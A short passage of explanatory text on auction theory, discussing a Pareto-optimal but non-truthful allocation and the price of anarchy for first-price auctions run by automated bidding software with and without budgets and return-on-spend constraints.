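This outcome is Pareto optimal and has a liquid welfare of 7.2, but the auction isn't truthful. Bidder 2 pays exactly what his share is worth to him, and he would gain about 0.10 by claiming to value item 2 at 3.8.

The price of anarchy of 2.188 also applies to first-price auctions in which each bidder chooses a single multiplier, as long as the bidding software maximises value minus payment. Some software instead maximises value subject to a minimum return on spending. When bidders using such software have budgets, the price of anarchy grows in proportion to the number of bidders.
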